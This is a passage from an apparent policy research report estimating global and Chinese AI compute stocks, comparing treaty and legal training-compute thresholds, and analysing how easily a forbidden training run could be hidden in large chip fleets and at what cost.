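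The world's remaining AI compute has many uses. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Google's own models for business customers. Companies also use AI compute for recommendation systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see. In mid-2025, outside analysts thought Meta split its chips about evenly between these systems and advanced AI. Smaller developers train their own language models, and many companies run models that anyone can download. Others use AI chips for images, biology or robotics.

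Training a recommendation system could be mistaken for training a chatbot. Meta's recommendation systems are large transformers, as are the models behind chatbots, so a monitor who could tell only that a site was training a large transformer would not know whether the model would choose advertisements or write software. At Meta, this ambiguity could apply to hundreds of thousands of chips.

The leading developers may soon hold a much larger share of global AI compute. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their holdings each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. Monitors would then have fewer organizations to watch, but each would have far more compute.

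### China's fleet

A monitor who wants to know whether a Chinese organization is carrying out a forbidden run has to consider a much smaller stock of compute than the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of all the compute in China. Together they come to 8 or 9 percent of the world total.

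Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar estimate based on customs records and domestic production: about 10 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. The ownership estimates do not cover chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, so a Chinese company could also carry out a training run on chips that are not counted as China's.

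The largest data center with Huawei chips for which detailed public estimates exist is much smaller than the largest American ones. The site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, up from 19,000 in June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Analysts based this estimate on satellite images of the buildings and their cooling equipment, company statements, and data on the chips. They expect 141,000 by early 2028. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, puts the site at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

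Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, about twice as much per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centers. A training run of a given size would therefore use roughly twice as much electricity on Horinger's chips, which should make it easier to detect from outside.

China's own factories cannot make its stock of AI compute grow as fast as the world's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China makes for it, Epoch AI estimates that it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Faster growth would require imports, legal or not. In April, Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 chip in China, where buyers had been limited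 to weaker chips.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, nevertheless plans a data center of about one gigawatt in Inner Mongolia, which could start partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the project. The site would have almost three times the power that analysts expect Horinger to reach.

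Estimates for China are also less certain than those for the United States. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese AI computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The interval for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, which equals 16 sites the size of Horinger in August. A training run is harder to hide in a smaller fleet because there is less lawful computing around it, but this may not help detection in China because outsiders don't know the size of its fleet very well.

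### How easy this background is to watch

Because ownership is concentrated, monitors could locate more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute with the cooperation of five companies. They would still have to find out who is using it, which can change without any chips being moved. In spring 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from SpaceXAI, a competitor. Cloud companies also divide much of their capacity among many customers, so monitors could learn little about individual computations from a list of owners.

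Large sites also make chips easier to locate. Epoch AI's database of 86 sites covers an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute, though it does not show what the chips are computing. The largest sites are growing faster than the world's stock. According to Epoch AI, the record for capacity at a single data center rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 to about 300,000 in June 2025, and has doubled every seven months since the launch of Colossus 1. This equals 3.3-fold growth a year. The background around a run hidden at one of these sites can therefore grow faster than the background worldwide.

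One benefit of fast growth for monitors is that old chips soon make up a small part of the total. If states registered every new AI chip from the beginning of 2027 and sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, then by the end of 2028 the register would cover about 85 percent of all the compute ever sold. However, the 53 million H100-equivalents from before 2027 would remain outside it until states found those chips or they wore out.

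## What a fixed compute limit amounts to as capacity grows

If the treaty limit stays fixed, as premise 1 of the argument from growth requires, it is easy to calculate how fast a run's share of the world's AI compute falls. But there are good reasons to expect a real limit to change.

### From FLOP to a share of the stock

Rearranging the formula for the size of a run, F, gives the number of H100-equivalents it needs, N:

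N = F / (peak speed × utilization × duration)

One H100 working for 90 days at 40 percent utilization performs about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 16,000 of them. If C is today's stock and g its yearly growth factor, the run's share after t years is:

s(t) = N / (C × g^t)

The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 and assumes the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year.

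| Size of run (FLOP) | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Share, end of 2025 | Share, end of 2026 | Share, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | 1 in 120,000 | 1 in 320,000 | 1 in 2.2 million |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | 1 in 1,200 (0.08%) | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | 1 in 120 (0.8%) | 1 in 320 | 1 in 2,200 |

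The last column implies a stock of about 350 million H100-equivalents, and shortages of money or electricity could easily keep the stock from growing that large. Probably only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, so shares of the working stock were about a quarter higher than shares of the total.

If global AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, a fixed-size training run's share of it halves in under nine months and falls to a tenth in 2.4 years. At 3.3-fold growth, the highest published estimate, the share halves in seven months. If growth slowed to 1.6-fold, the share would take 18 months to halve and almost five years to fall to a tenth.

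### Utilization, number format and duration

Higher utilization would change these results little. Utilization can rise at most 2.5-fold from 40 percent, which would reduce the share only about as much as one year of growth in the stock. Epoch AI found utilization rising about 1.1-fold a year, based on estimates for only 22 models. At that rate, a run would need a quarter fewer chips after three years, while the stock would be almost 18 times as large.

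The number format matters about as much, because H100-equivalents count eight-bit operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the Colossus data center, which has 200,000 chips of the H100's generation, at 2.0 × 10^20 16-bit operations per second. This is 10^15 per chip, half the eight-bit speed, so a developer who trained entirely in 16-bit arithmetic would need about twice as many chips to perform the same FLOP in the same time.

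A violator can use fewer chips by training for longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 49,000 H100-equivalents for 30 days, 16,000 for 90 days or 4,000 for a year. Epoch AI examined 38 large language models and found that training runs had been getting about 1.4 times as long each year. It estimated that runs of more than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. That advantage matters less to a violator who has 4,000 secret chips and no way to get more. However, a longer run gives monitors more time to find it.

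Stretching out a run lowers its share of the chips in use but not its share of the year's computing. At 40 percent utilization, 20 million H100-equivalents perform about 5 × 10^29 FLOP a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP is one five-thousandth of that, whether it takes a month or the whole year. Monitors who check annual electricity use would have to detect this fraction, which is smaller than a month-long run's share of the chips in use.

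### The world, a country or one company

The world's total compute is rarely the right baseline for judging a run's size, because monitors usually have to check a particular country, company or site. A run that is barely noticeable in the world total can be obvious in a single data center. This table uses estimates for the end of 2025, except for Huawei's Horinger site, which uses an estimate for August 2026.

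| Stock or fleet | H100-equivalents | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run | Share of a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 20 million | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Chips that Google owns | 5 million | 0.3% | 3% |
| Compute that OpenAI uses | 1.74 million | 0.9% | 9% |
| China, including smuggled chips | 1.7 million | 1% | 10% |
| Compute that SpaceXAI uses | 615,000 | 2.6% | 26% |
| Horinger | 81,000 | 20% | More than the whole site |

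Horinger could still complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, but it would need about six months with every chip working on it.

These shares also depend on uncertain estimates of how much compute each company or country has. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI's compute implies a share between 0.7 and 1.3 percent for the smaller run. The uncertainty is greater for China. Pilz and colleagues attributed 15 percent of the capacity in their dataset to China in early 2025, but the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. If China had 15 percent of the 20 million, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 0.5 percent of its stock, half the figure in the table.

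Fleets also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied 16 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, 4 percent at the end of 2024 and 0.9 percent at the end of 2025. When a fleet quadruples every year, the share needed for a run of fixed size halves every six months. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's plans and spending suggested that its compute would roughly quadruple again in 2026.

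A fixed-size run's share of total compute might shrink more slowly in China, because its domestic factories cannot match the world's growth. If China's compute stock grew 1.5-fold a year, for example, the run's share of it would take about 20 months to halve.

### Limits in proposed agreements and in law

Some proposals would ban training runs that exceed a compute limit, others would require a license for them, and most existing laws only require the developer to disclose information and manage risks.

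Koopmanschap and Barten found specific limits in four recent proposals: MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*; *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Bans runs above (FLOP) | Requires monitoring or a license above (FLOP) | Limits on computing speed or cluster size |
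|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^22 | Monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s |
| *Building the Pause Button* | 10^25 | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | License above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | License above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

A limit on speed restricts how many chips a developer can use at once, so it can matter more than the limit on total FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, which is about the peak speed of 5,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a cluster of that size would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 FLOP. A developer with a single large cluster would therefore break the speed limit long before its run reached the limit on total FLOP.

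MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone have up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent utilization, such a cluster would take two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the point at which the draft bans training. The draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train an existing model, a limit the same cluster could reach in three months. This limit is lower because a developer can improve a capable model substantially with relatively little extra compute.

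Earlier proposals vary even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists limits of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. One H100 would reach the lowest in about two weeks. Miotti and Wasil proposed that limit, and Miotti later co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, whose ban starts a million times higher. The difference partly reflects the proposals' different designs, but it also shows how little agreement there is on where to set a limit.

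The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. Their developers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would initially have covered models above the same limit. SB 53, a narrower California law from 2025, also applies above 10^26 FLOP. It requires developers to publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same limit.

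None of these laws bans a training run because of its size. A company that hides a run from regulators avoids paperwork and scrutiny, whereas a state that hides one under MIRI's proposed treaty might be doing what the treaty is meant to prevent. The incentives to hide a run therefore differ, even at the same number of FLOP.

### Why a limit may have to fall

To keep covering the same capabilities, a compute limit would have to fall as fast as training methods improve. MIRI's draft treaty uses a 2024 estimate that the FLOP needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous value each year. At that rate, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years.

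Progress of this kind would make hiding easier even if nobody built another data center. After three years, the run would need about 600 H100-equivalents for 90 days instead of 16,000. After just over six years, it would need only 16, the most that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities. The treaty's drafters warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous too, and doubt that monitoring them would be feasible or morally desirable.

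Progress can come in jumps, which give negotiators less time to adjust than a steady trend would. The draft treaty cites an estimate that a single invention, the transformer, reduced the compute requirement about 7-fold, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress. A limit that was safe when the parties signed might be far too high after one such discovery, and the monitors might not know about it.

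The drafters therefore want to restrict research on better training methods as well as large training runs. If those restrictions worked, a fixed limit would make more sense. Enforcing them would be a separate problem, since monitors would have to watch researchers as well as chips. The drafters think this is feasible, partly because the people with the necessary skills probably number only in the thousands or tens of thousands.

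The threefold estimate is also fairly old for such a fast-changing field. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) see a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so in OpenAI's measurements of how well its models predict text. This could come from more compute, better methods or both, so it does not give a new rate of algorithmic progress, but it is a reason not to treat the old rate as an upper bound.

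### Why a limit may have to rise

A fixed limit that once covered only a few unusual models can come to cover ordinary ones as compute gets cheaper. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit set low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Several models near the frontier in 2025 already exceeded it. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would forbid anyone to train models of that size again.

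Epoch AI identified 33 models above the European limit of 10^25 FLOP. The developers of several of these models had published too little to calculate the compute directly, so researchers inferred it from the models' performance. Outsiders may therefore not know whether a training run exceeded a limit, even when a company openly sells the resulting model.

The first known model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. That year, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above this level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. "Notable" here means state-of-the-art, highly cited or historically significant. The projection for 2027 ranged from about 10 models under conservative assumptions to 80 under aggressive ones, because it depends heavily on investment and on how many developers train near the largest size.

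Growth from 30 to 200 models in three years would mean about one new model a week above the limit. An agency could probably manage if it only had to read a safety report for each, but testing every model thoroughly would be much harder. Epoch AI expected a regulatory limit of 10^26 FLOP to become difficult to operate. The actual number of models would be higher than projected, because the projection leaves out obscure ones. For limits well below the largest runs, there could easily be four times as many published models as projected.

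Regulators might respond by raising the limit so that it still covers only the largest runs. If the limit changes by a factor r each year, the share of the world's stock occupied by a run at the limit changes by a factor r/g. The table starts with a limit of 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2025, when a run of that size occupied 1 in 1,200 of the world's H100-equivalents, and assumes that the stock grows 2.6-fold a year (g = 2.6).

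| Yearly change in the limit | Yearly change in the share | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls to a third | Falls 7.8-fold | 1 in 580,000 |
| Stays fixed | Falls 2.6-fold | 1 in 22,000 |
| Rises 2.6-fold | None | 1 in 1,200 |
| Rises 5-fold | Rises 1.9-fold | 1 in 170 |

A fixed limit is thus in the middle of the plausible range. Premise 1 understates the problem if regulators lower the limit as dangerous capabilities come to require less compute, and overstates it if they raise the limit to spare ordinary models. Raising the limit would keep a run at the limit conspicuous, but only by permitting runs that the old limit was meant to stop, which developers would then have no need to hide.

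### Limits on measured ability

Some late-2026 proposals would base limits on what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

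Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities a model assigns to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). With natural logarithms, a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one half.

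Davidmanheim objects that values per token are not comparable across companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 690. If one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their log-perplexities are 0.69 and 0.575. Dividing the total penalty by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily produce a shared test set.

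Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues point out that a model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones or disagree with a company about whether an unusual training method counts as cheating.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the related objection that a limit on perplexity could push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Perplexity is measured before that stage. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier of such models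 (95 percent interval 35 to 75). If the same held for the leading companies, which is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

For detecting secret runs, a perplexity limit works much like a compute limit that falls every year. Better training methods let a developer reach the same perplexity with fewer FLOP, so the smallest run that could break the rule keeps shrinking. Negotiators would have to revise the limit less often, but monitors would have to find ever smaller runs, still by watching chips.

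A cap could even cause the required compute to drop suddenly. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies would keep improving their training methods while the cap kept them from using the improvements to make larger advances. If someone leaked or stole those methods, a violator could use several years of progress at once. They still favor the cap because it would provide more time, and they suggest limiting algorithmic progress as well.

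### Runs that grow with the frontier

The main objection to the argument from the falling share is that the most advanced ("frontier") AI requires ever larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 percent interval 4 to 6). If the stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year, the share used by a frontier run that always takes 90 days would rise 1.9-fold a year. A violator trying to match the leading developers would find it harder to hide over time, at least by this measure.

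The largest training run with a public estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, it would have needed about 81,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. If sales followed a steady trend, chipmakers had sold roughly 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025, so the run would have used about 0.7 percent of them. A 10^25 FLOP run of the same length would have used about 0.014 percent.

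Developers have probably trained larger models since then, but they publish little about them. They have the capacity, since a tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could perform about 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

However, part of the 5-fold growth came from longer runs and better utilization, which don't require more chips. If runs get 1.4 times as long each year and utilization rises 1.1-fold, a frontier run needs only about 3.2 times as many H100-equivalents each year. Its share of the stock then rises 1.25-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, the share barely changes. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew even more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The evidence therefore fits a roughly steady or slowly rising frontier share better than a rapidly rising one.

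The trend could change in either direction. Epoch AI expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, so developers would have to add chips faster to keep increasing training compute at the same rate. They may instead spend more on other work. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers run many experiments to find the right method before committing to a long, expensive run. Grok 4 had more training data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A violator with good methods may therefore need much less compute than the largest run at the time uses.

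How much compute a violator needs also depends on what makes the secret model dangerous. If the danger is a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen, the violator needs enough compute for that ability, however large the leading models are. Algorithmic progress reduces this amount every year. But if the danger is that a state gains a decisive lead over its rivals, that state has to surpass their models, so the compute it needs depends heavily on the size of frontier runs.

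If all other parties obeyed a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, a violator could take the lead with a run only a few times larger, and the size needed to lead would no longer grow 5-fold a year. Meanwhile, the lawful stock of compute could keep growing to serve users. The objection that frontier runs keep growing is therefore strongest against agreements that only require developers to report large runs, and much weaker against a ban that most parties obey.

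An agreement could also slow the growth of the stock of AI chips. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, MIRI's draft treaty and *Building the Pause Button* include caps on chip production. If such a cap held sales at 33 million H100-equivalents a year, the extrapolated figure for 2026, the total ever sold would grow from 53 million at the end of 2026 to 152 million at the end of 2029. Counting from the end of 2026, a fixed run's share of the total would take more than 14 years to fall tenfold, compared with 2.4 years at the recent growth rate.

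## Hiding a run inside a commercial fleet: from whom and at what cost

A 10^26 FLOP run that occupies 16,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days would have taken up less than 1 percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Whether such a small share helps hide the run depends on who is looking. A cloud provider knows how many chips each customer rents because it bills for them, while a rival government may know only that a data center is large and uses a lot of electricity.

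### A customer and its cloud provider

Cloud providers meter every customer because they charge by the chip and the hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) points out that the order itself shows the provider what hardware a customer wants, so the provider doesn't need to read any code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) examined the records that large and small providers already keep, including billing records of which hardware a customer ordered and for how many hours. Customers would find these records very difficult or impossible to alter. Providers also track power use and the traffic between servers to keep the service running. Names and addresses are easier to fake, so the paper suggests the kind of background checks that banks run on high-risk clients.

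The customer's rental bill limits how large a run they could have carried out. An H100-equivalent can perform at most 7.1 × 10^18 eight-bit operations in an hour, so a run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 14 million H100-equivalent hours, even if no chip is ever idle. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour on 28 November. The table uses that price.

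| Size of run (FLOP) | Fewest chip-hours possible | Smallest possible bill | Bill at 40 percent utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 140,000 | $0.4 million | $1 million |
| 10^25 | 1.4 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| 10^26 | 14 million | $41 million | $100 million |
| 10^27 | 140 million | $410 million | $1 billion |

If the limit is 10^26 FLOP, a provider can rule out every customer whose total bill is below about $41 million without asking what they computed. Some newer chips can also do four-bit arithmetic, which is even faster, so a careful provider would set the cutoff lower. This works much less well for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because plenty of ordinary businesses could spend $400,000 on AI chips.

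A customer who uses 35 million chip-hours gets the same bill whether the provider owns one million chips or five million. Growth still matters, because it adds other customers with bills that large. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* treated an order for tens of thousands of linked chips as a sign that a customer probably planned large-scale training. That sign becomes less informative as more companies need that many chips just to serve their users.

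The provider has to find out what customers above the cutoff are doing with the chips. The know-your-customer paper says that a customer's stated purpose is hard to check, partly because serving users also takes a lot of compute. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data.

Physical measurements can help detect training runs. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, large-scale training tends to keep chips working at a fairly constant rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data center's power meter and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. A customer could try to disguise these patterns, but doing so would probably make training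 slower or less efficient.

A customer might also split a run among several providers, so that each sees only part of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers report in a standard format, which would let regulators add up what a customer buys from each. This is easier while five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, but the many smaller providers would have to report too.

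### A company and its own government

A government that has made no special demands sees company accounts, building permits and whatever statistics the law requires. In the European Union, for example, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have to report their energy use, installed power and data traffic. At 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the figure for OpenAI's data centers, the rule covers sites with more than about 450 H100-equivalents, and the 16,000 in the example would need about 18 megawatts. Their owner would have to report the site by law, but the statistics would not show what the chips computed.

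A company's ability to hide a training run in its fleet depends largely on whether it rents its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so other companies hold the billing records, and the authorities can demand them with a warrant. The government can then learn almost as much as the cloud provider knows, so a larger fleet hides little from it. Google and Meta own most of the chips they use. The same company can then train the model, meter the electricity and keep the accounts, so outsiders see only totals.

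Estimates of a company's total compute can be very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 from the power capacity OpenAI had disclosed, with a 90 percent interval wide enough to contain almost 60 runs of 16,000 H100-equivalents each. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported spending, was only 6 percent lower. But for the end of 2024, the two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000 H100-equivalents, a difference more than seven times the size of one run.

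Estimates for Anthropic are less certain. According to a leaked OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but press reports indicate that its 2025 cloud bill was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, such as cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year. None of them involves concealment, which is one reason a government would have difficulty detecting a hidden run by looking for gaps like this.

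If such estimates stay equally accurate in percentage terms, the error, measured in chips, grows in proportion to the fleet, as in premise 3. But governments can question a company's staff under oath and order it to open its internal records, so they don't have to rely on estimates.

They can also trace payments for chips. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) compares a company that spreads out its chip purchases to a bank customer who splits a large deposit to stay below a reporting limit. Investigators have long experience of finding such customers. But this method seems better suited to exposing a secret cluster than a run hidden in an existing fleet, because a company that already owns a million chips doesn't need to buy more.

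### A company and its government against a foreign state

When the company's government helps hide the run, the foreign state can't count on warrants or honest official statistics. Harack and colleagues conclude that, without cooperation, states can learn in broad terms what other states are doing, including how much they invest in chips and power, but can't reliably learn which computations they run.

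Public research gives some idea of how much outsiders can see, though intelligence agencies presumably know more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's database of data centers covered about 46 percent of the world's working AI compute by 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent.

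The size of the surrounding fleet matters most in this case, because the foreign state sees only totals. In 2023, the run would have needed about a sixth of OpenAI's compute, and an observer who knew the company's lawful activities reasonably well might have noticed it. No outside estimate is precise enough to reveal that 1 percent of the compute is unaccounted for.

An agreement could give the foreign state more information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. A fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 provides about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the run needs 35 million of them, so the verified entries would have to cover more than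 99 percent of the fleet's time. For a fleet four times as large, they would have to cover about 99.8 percent. This is hard to achieve by checking totals but more manageable if inspectors can account for each chip.

According to the same report, measurements such as power use would probably not be enough to classify a chip's work when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the inspectors. The later simulations by Kimpson and colleagues are more encouraging, but they assume the monitors have a trustworthy meter at the site, which the host state would have to allow.

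A foreign state is much better placed if the chips are in a country where it has legal power. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the export-control office behind the rule, says it should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule gives cloud providers a strong reason to find out who their customers really are, but it gives them no way to determine whether those customers are training a model or running one.

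### Insiders and their own company

A few employees who wanted to train a model secretly would have to hide it from their own company, the best-informed observer. The company can see who started each computing job, which chips it used and for how long. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider keeps a separate record that the employees probably can't change.

Managers could easily overlook the loss of 1 percent of their compute, especially where researchers run many experiments. An experiment that ran longer than its description suggested might go unnoticed in a department with hundreds of thousands of chips. A larger fleet therefore helps insiders hide a run if managers look mainly at totals and let researchers describe their own jobs.

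A company that wants to catch a hidden run can sort its jobs by size and ask someone to explain the largest. A run that used 16,000 chips for three months would be near the top of that list at most companies. The risk is greater when the insiders are senior enough to approve the explanation themselves, because they could give the run an innocent name and an official budget. The people best placed to object would then be the board, the auditors and any engineers who realized that the work did not match the name.

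### Whether growth creates spare room

A hidden run needs chips that would otherwise be idle or doing other work. According to Epoch AI, AI data centers typically use an average of 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity, leaving 20 to 40 percent unused because of idle time and maintenance. The example run would occupy only 1.4 percent of Colossus 2, the largest data center by compute.

Not all of this capacity is available. Chips under repair cannot train anything, and chips that serve users may be idle at night but busy during the day. Chips that are free for only an hour at a time are also inconvenient for training, because a large run usually needs many connected chips to work together for weeks. Average power use therefore gives an upper estimate of the spare capacity, which is probably much too high.

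Growth makes a run of fixed size easier to hide if the idle fraction of the fleet stays the same. Suppose a fifth of OpenAI's chips had been idle and usable at any time, which is almost certainly an overestimate. That would have been about 21,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, barely enough for the run, and about 350,000 at the end of 2025, enough for more than 20 such runs at once.

The idle fraction depends on supply and demand, and both changed quickly in 2026. In the spring, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent and that customers were rushing to secure chips at both hyperscalers and smaller cloud companies. In such a market, a company that diverts 16,000 chips from lawful work has to deny them to a paying customer or its own researchers. People who have been waiting months for chips are likely to ask where they went.

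Signs of a surplus had appeared by late November. In The Information, *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited chip brokers who thought some startups had rented too much. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Anthropic was returning rented chips and SpaceX was cutting its rents.

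In the last week of November, EconoTimes recorded price increases of 2 percent for the H100 and 15 percent for the newer H200, but a fall of 6 percent for the B300, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that chip rents and the prices of AI output moved in opposite directions over the whole year, although both are common measures of demand. Scarcity may have made hiding a run somewhat harder in April than in November, but it would be unwise to design a treaty around this effect.

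A surplus can also make a hidden run easier to detect. A company that wants to rent out its idle servers first has to find out which ones are idle, and that inventory could reveal chips that are busy when they should be idle. But subletting puts another company between the cloud provider and the chips' user, so the provider may no longer know who that user is.

### The price of displaced work

The run needs about 35 million chip-hours, which cost $102 million at the late-November H100 price and roughly $95 million to $130 million at other prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53 an hour, much higher than the transaction price of $2.74. The B200, another Blackwell chip, cost $9.52 an hour in late November, or about $3.80 per H100-equivalent.

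A company that owns its chips loses about $100 million in revenue if it hides the run on chips that customers would have rented. If the chips would have been idle, it pays for little more than electricity, which comes to around $4 million for 18 megawatts plus cooling at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A surplus of chips could therefore cut the cost of hiding the run by a factor of about 25.

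The table compares the full rental cost of $102 million with yearly spending. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. The figure for hyperscalers is a rough estimate. The five largest have 71 percent of the world's AI compute, and the estimate assumes that they also account for 71 percent of about $1 trillion in spending on AI chips and data centers, and that each spends the same amount.

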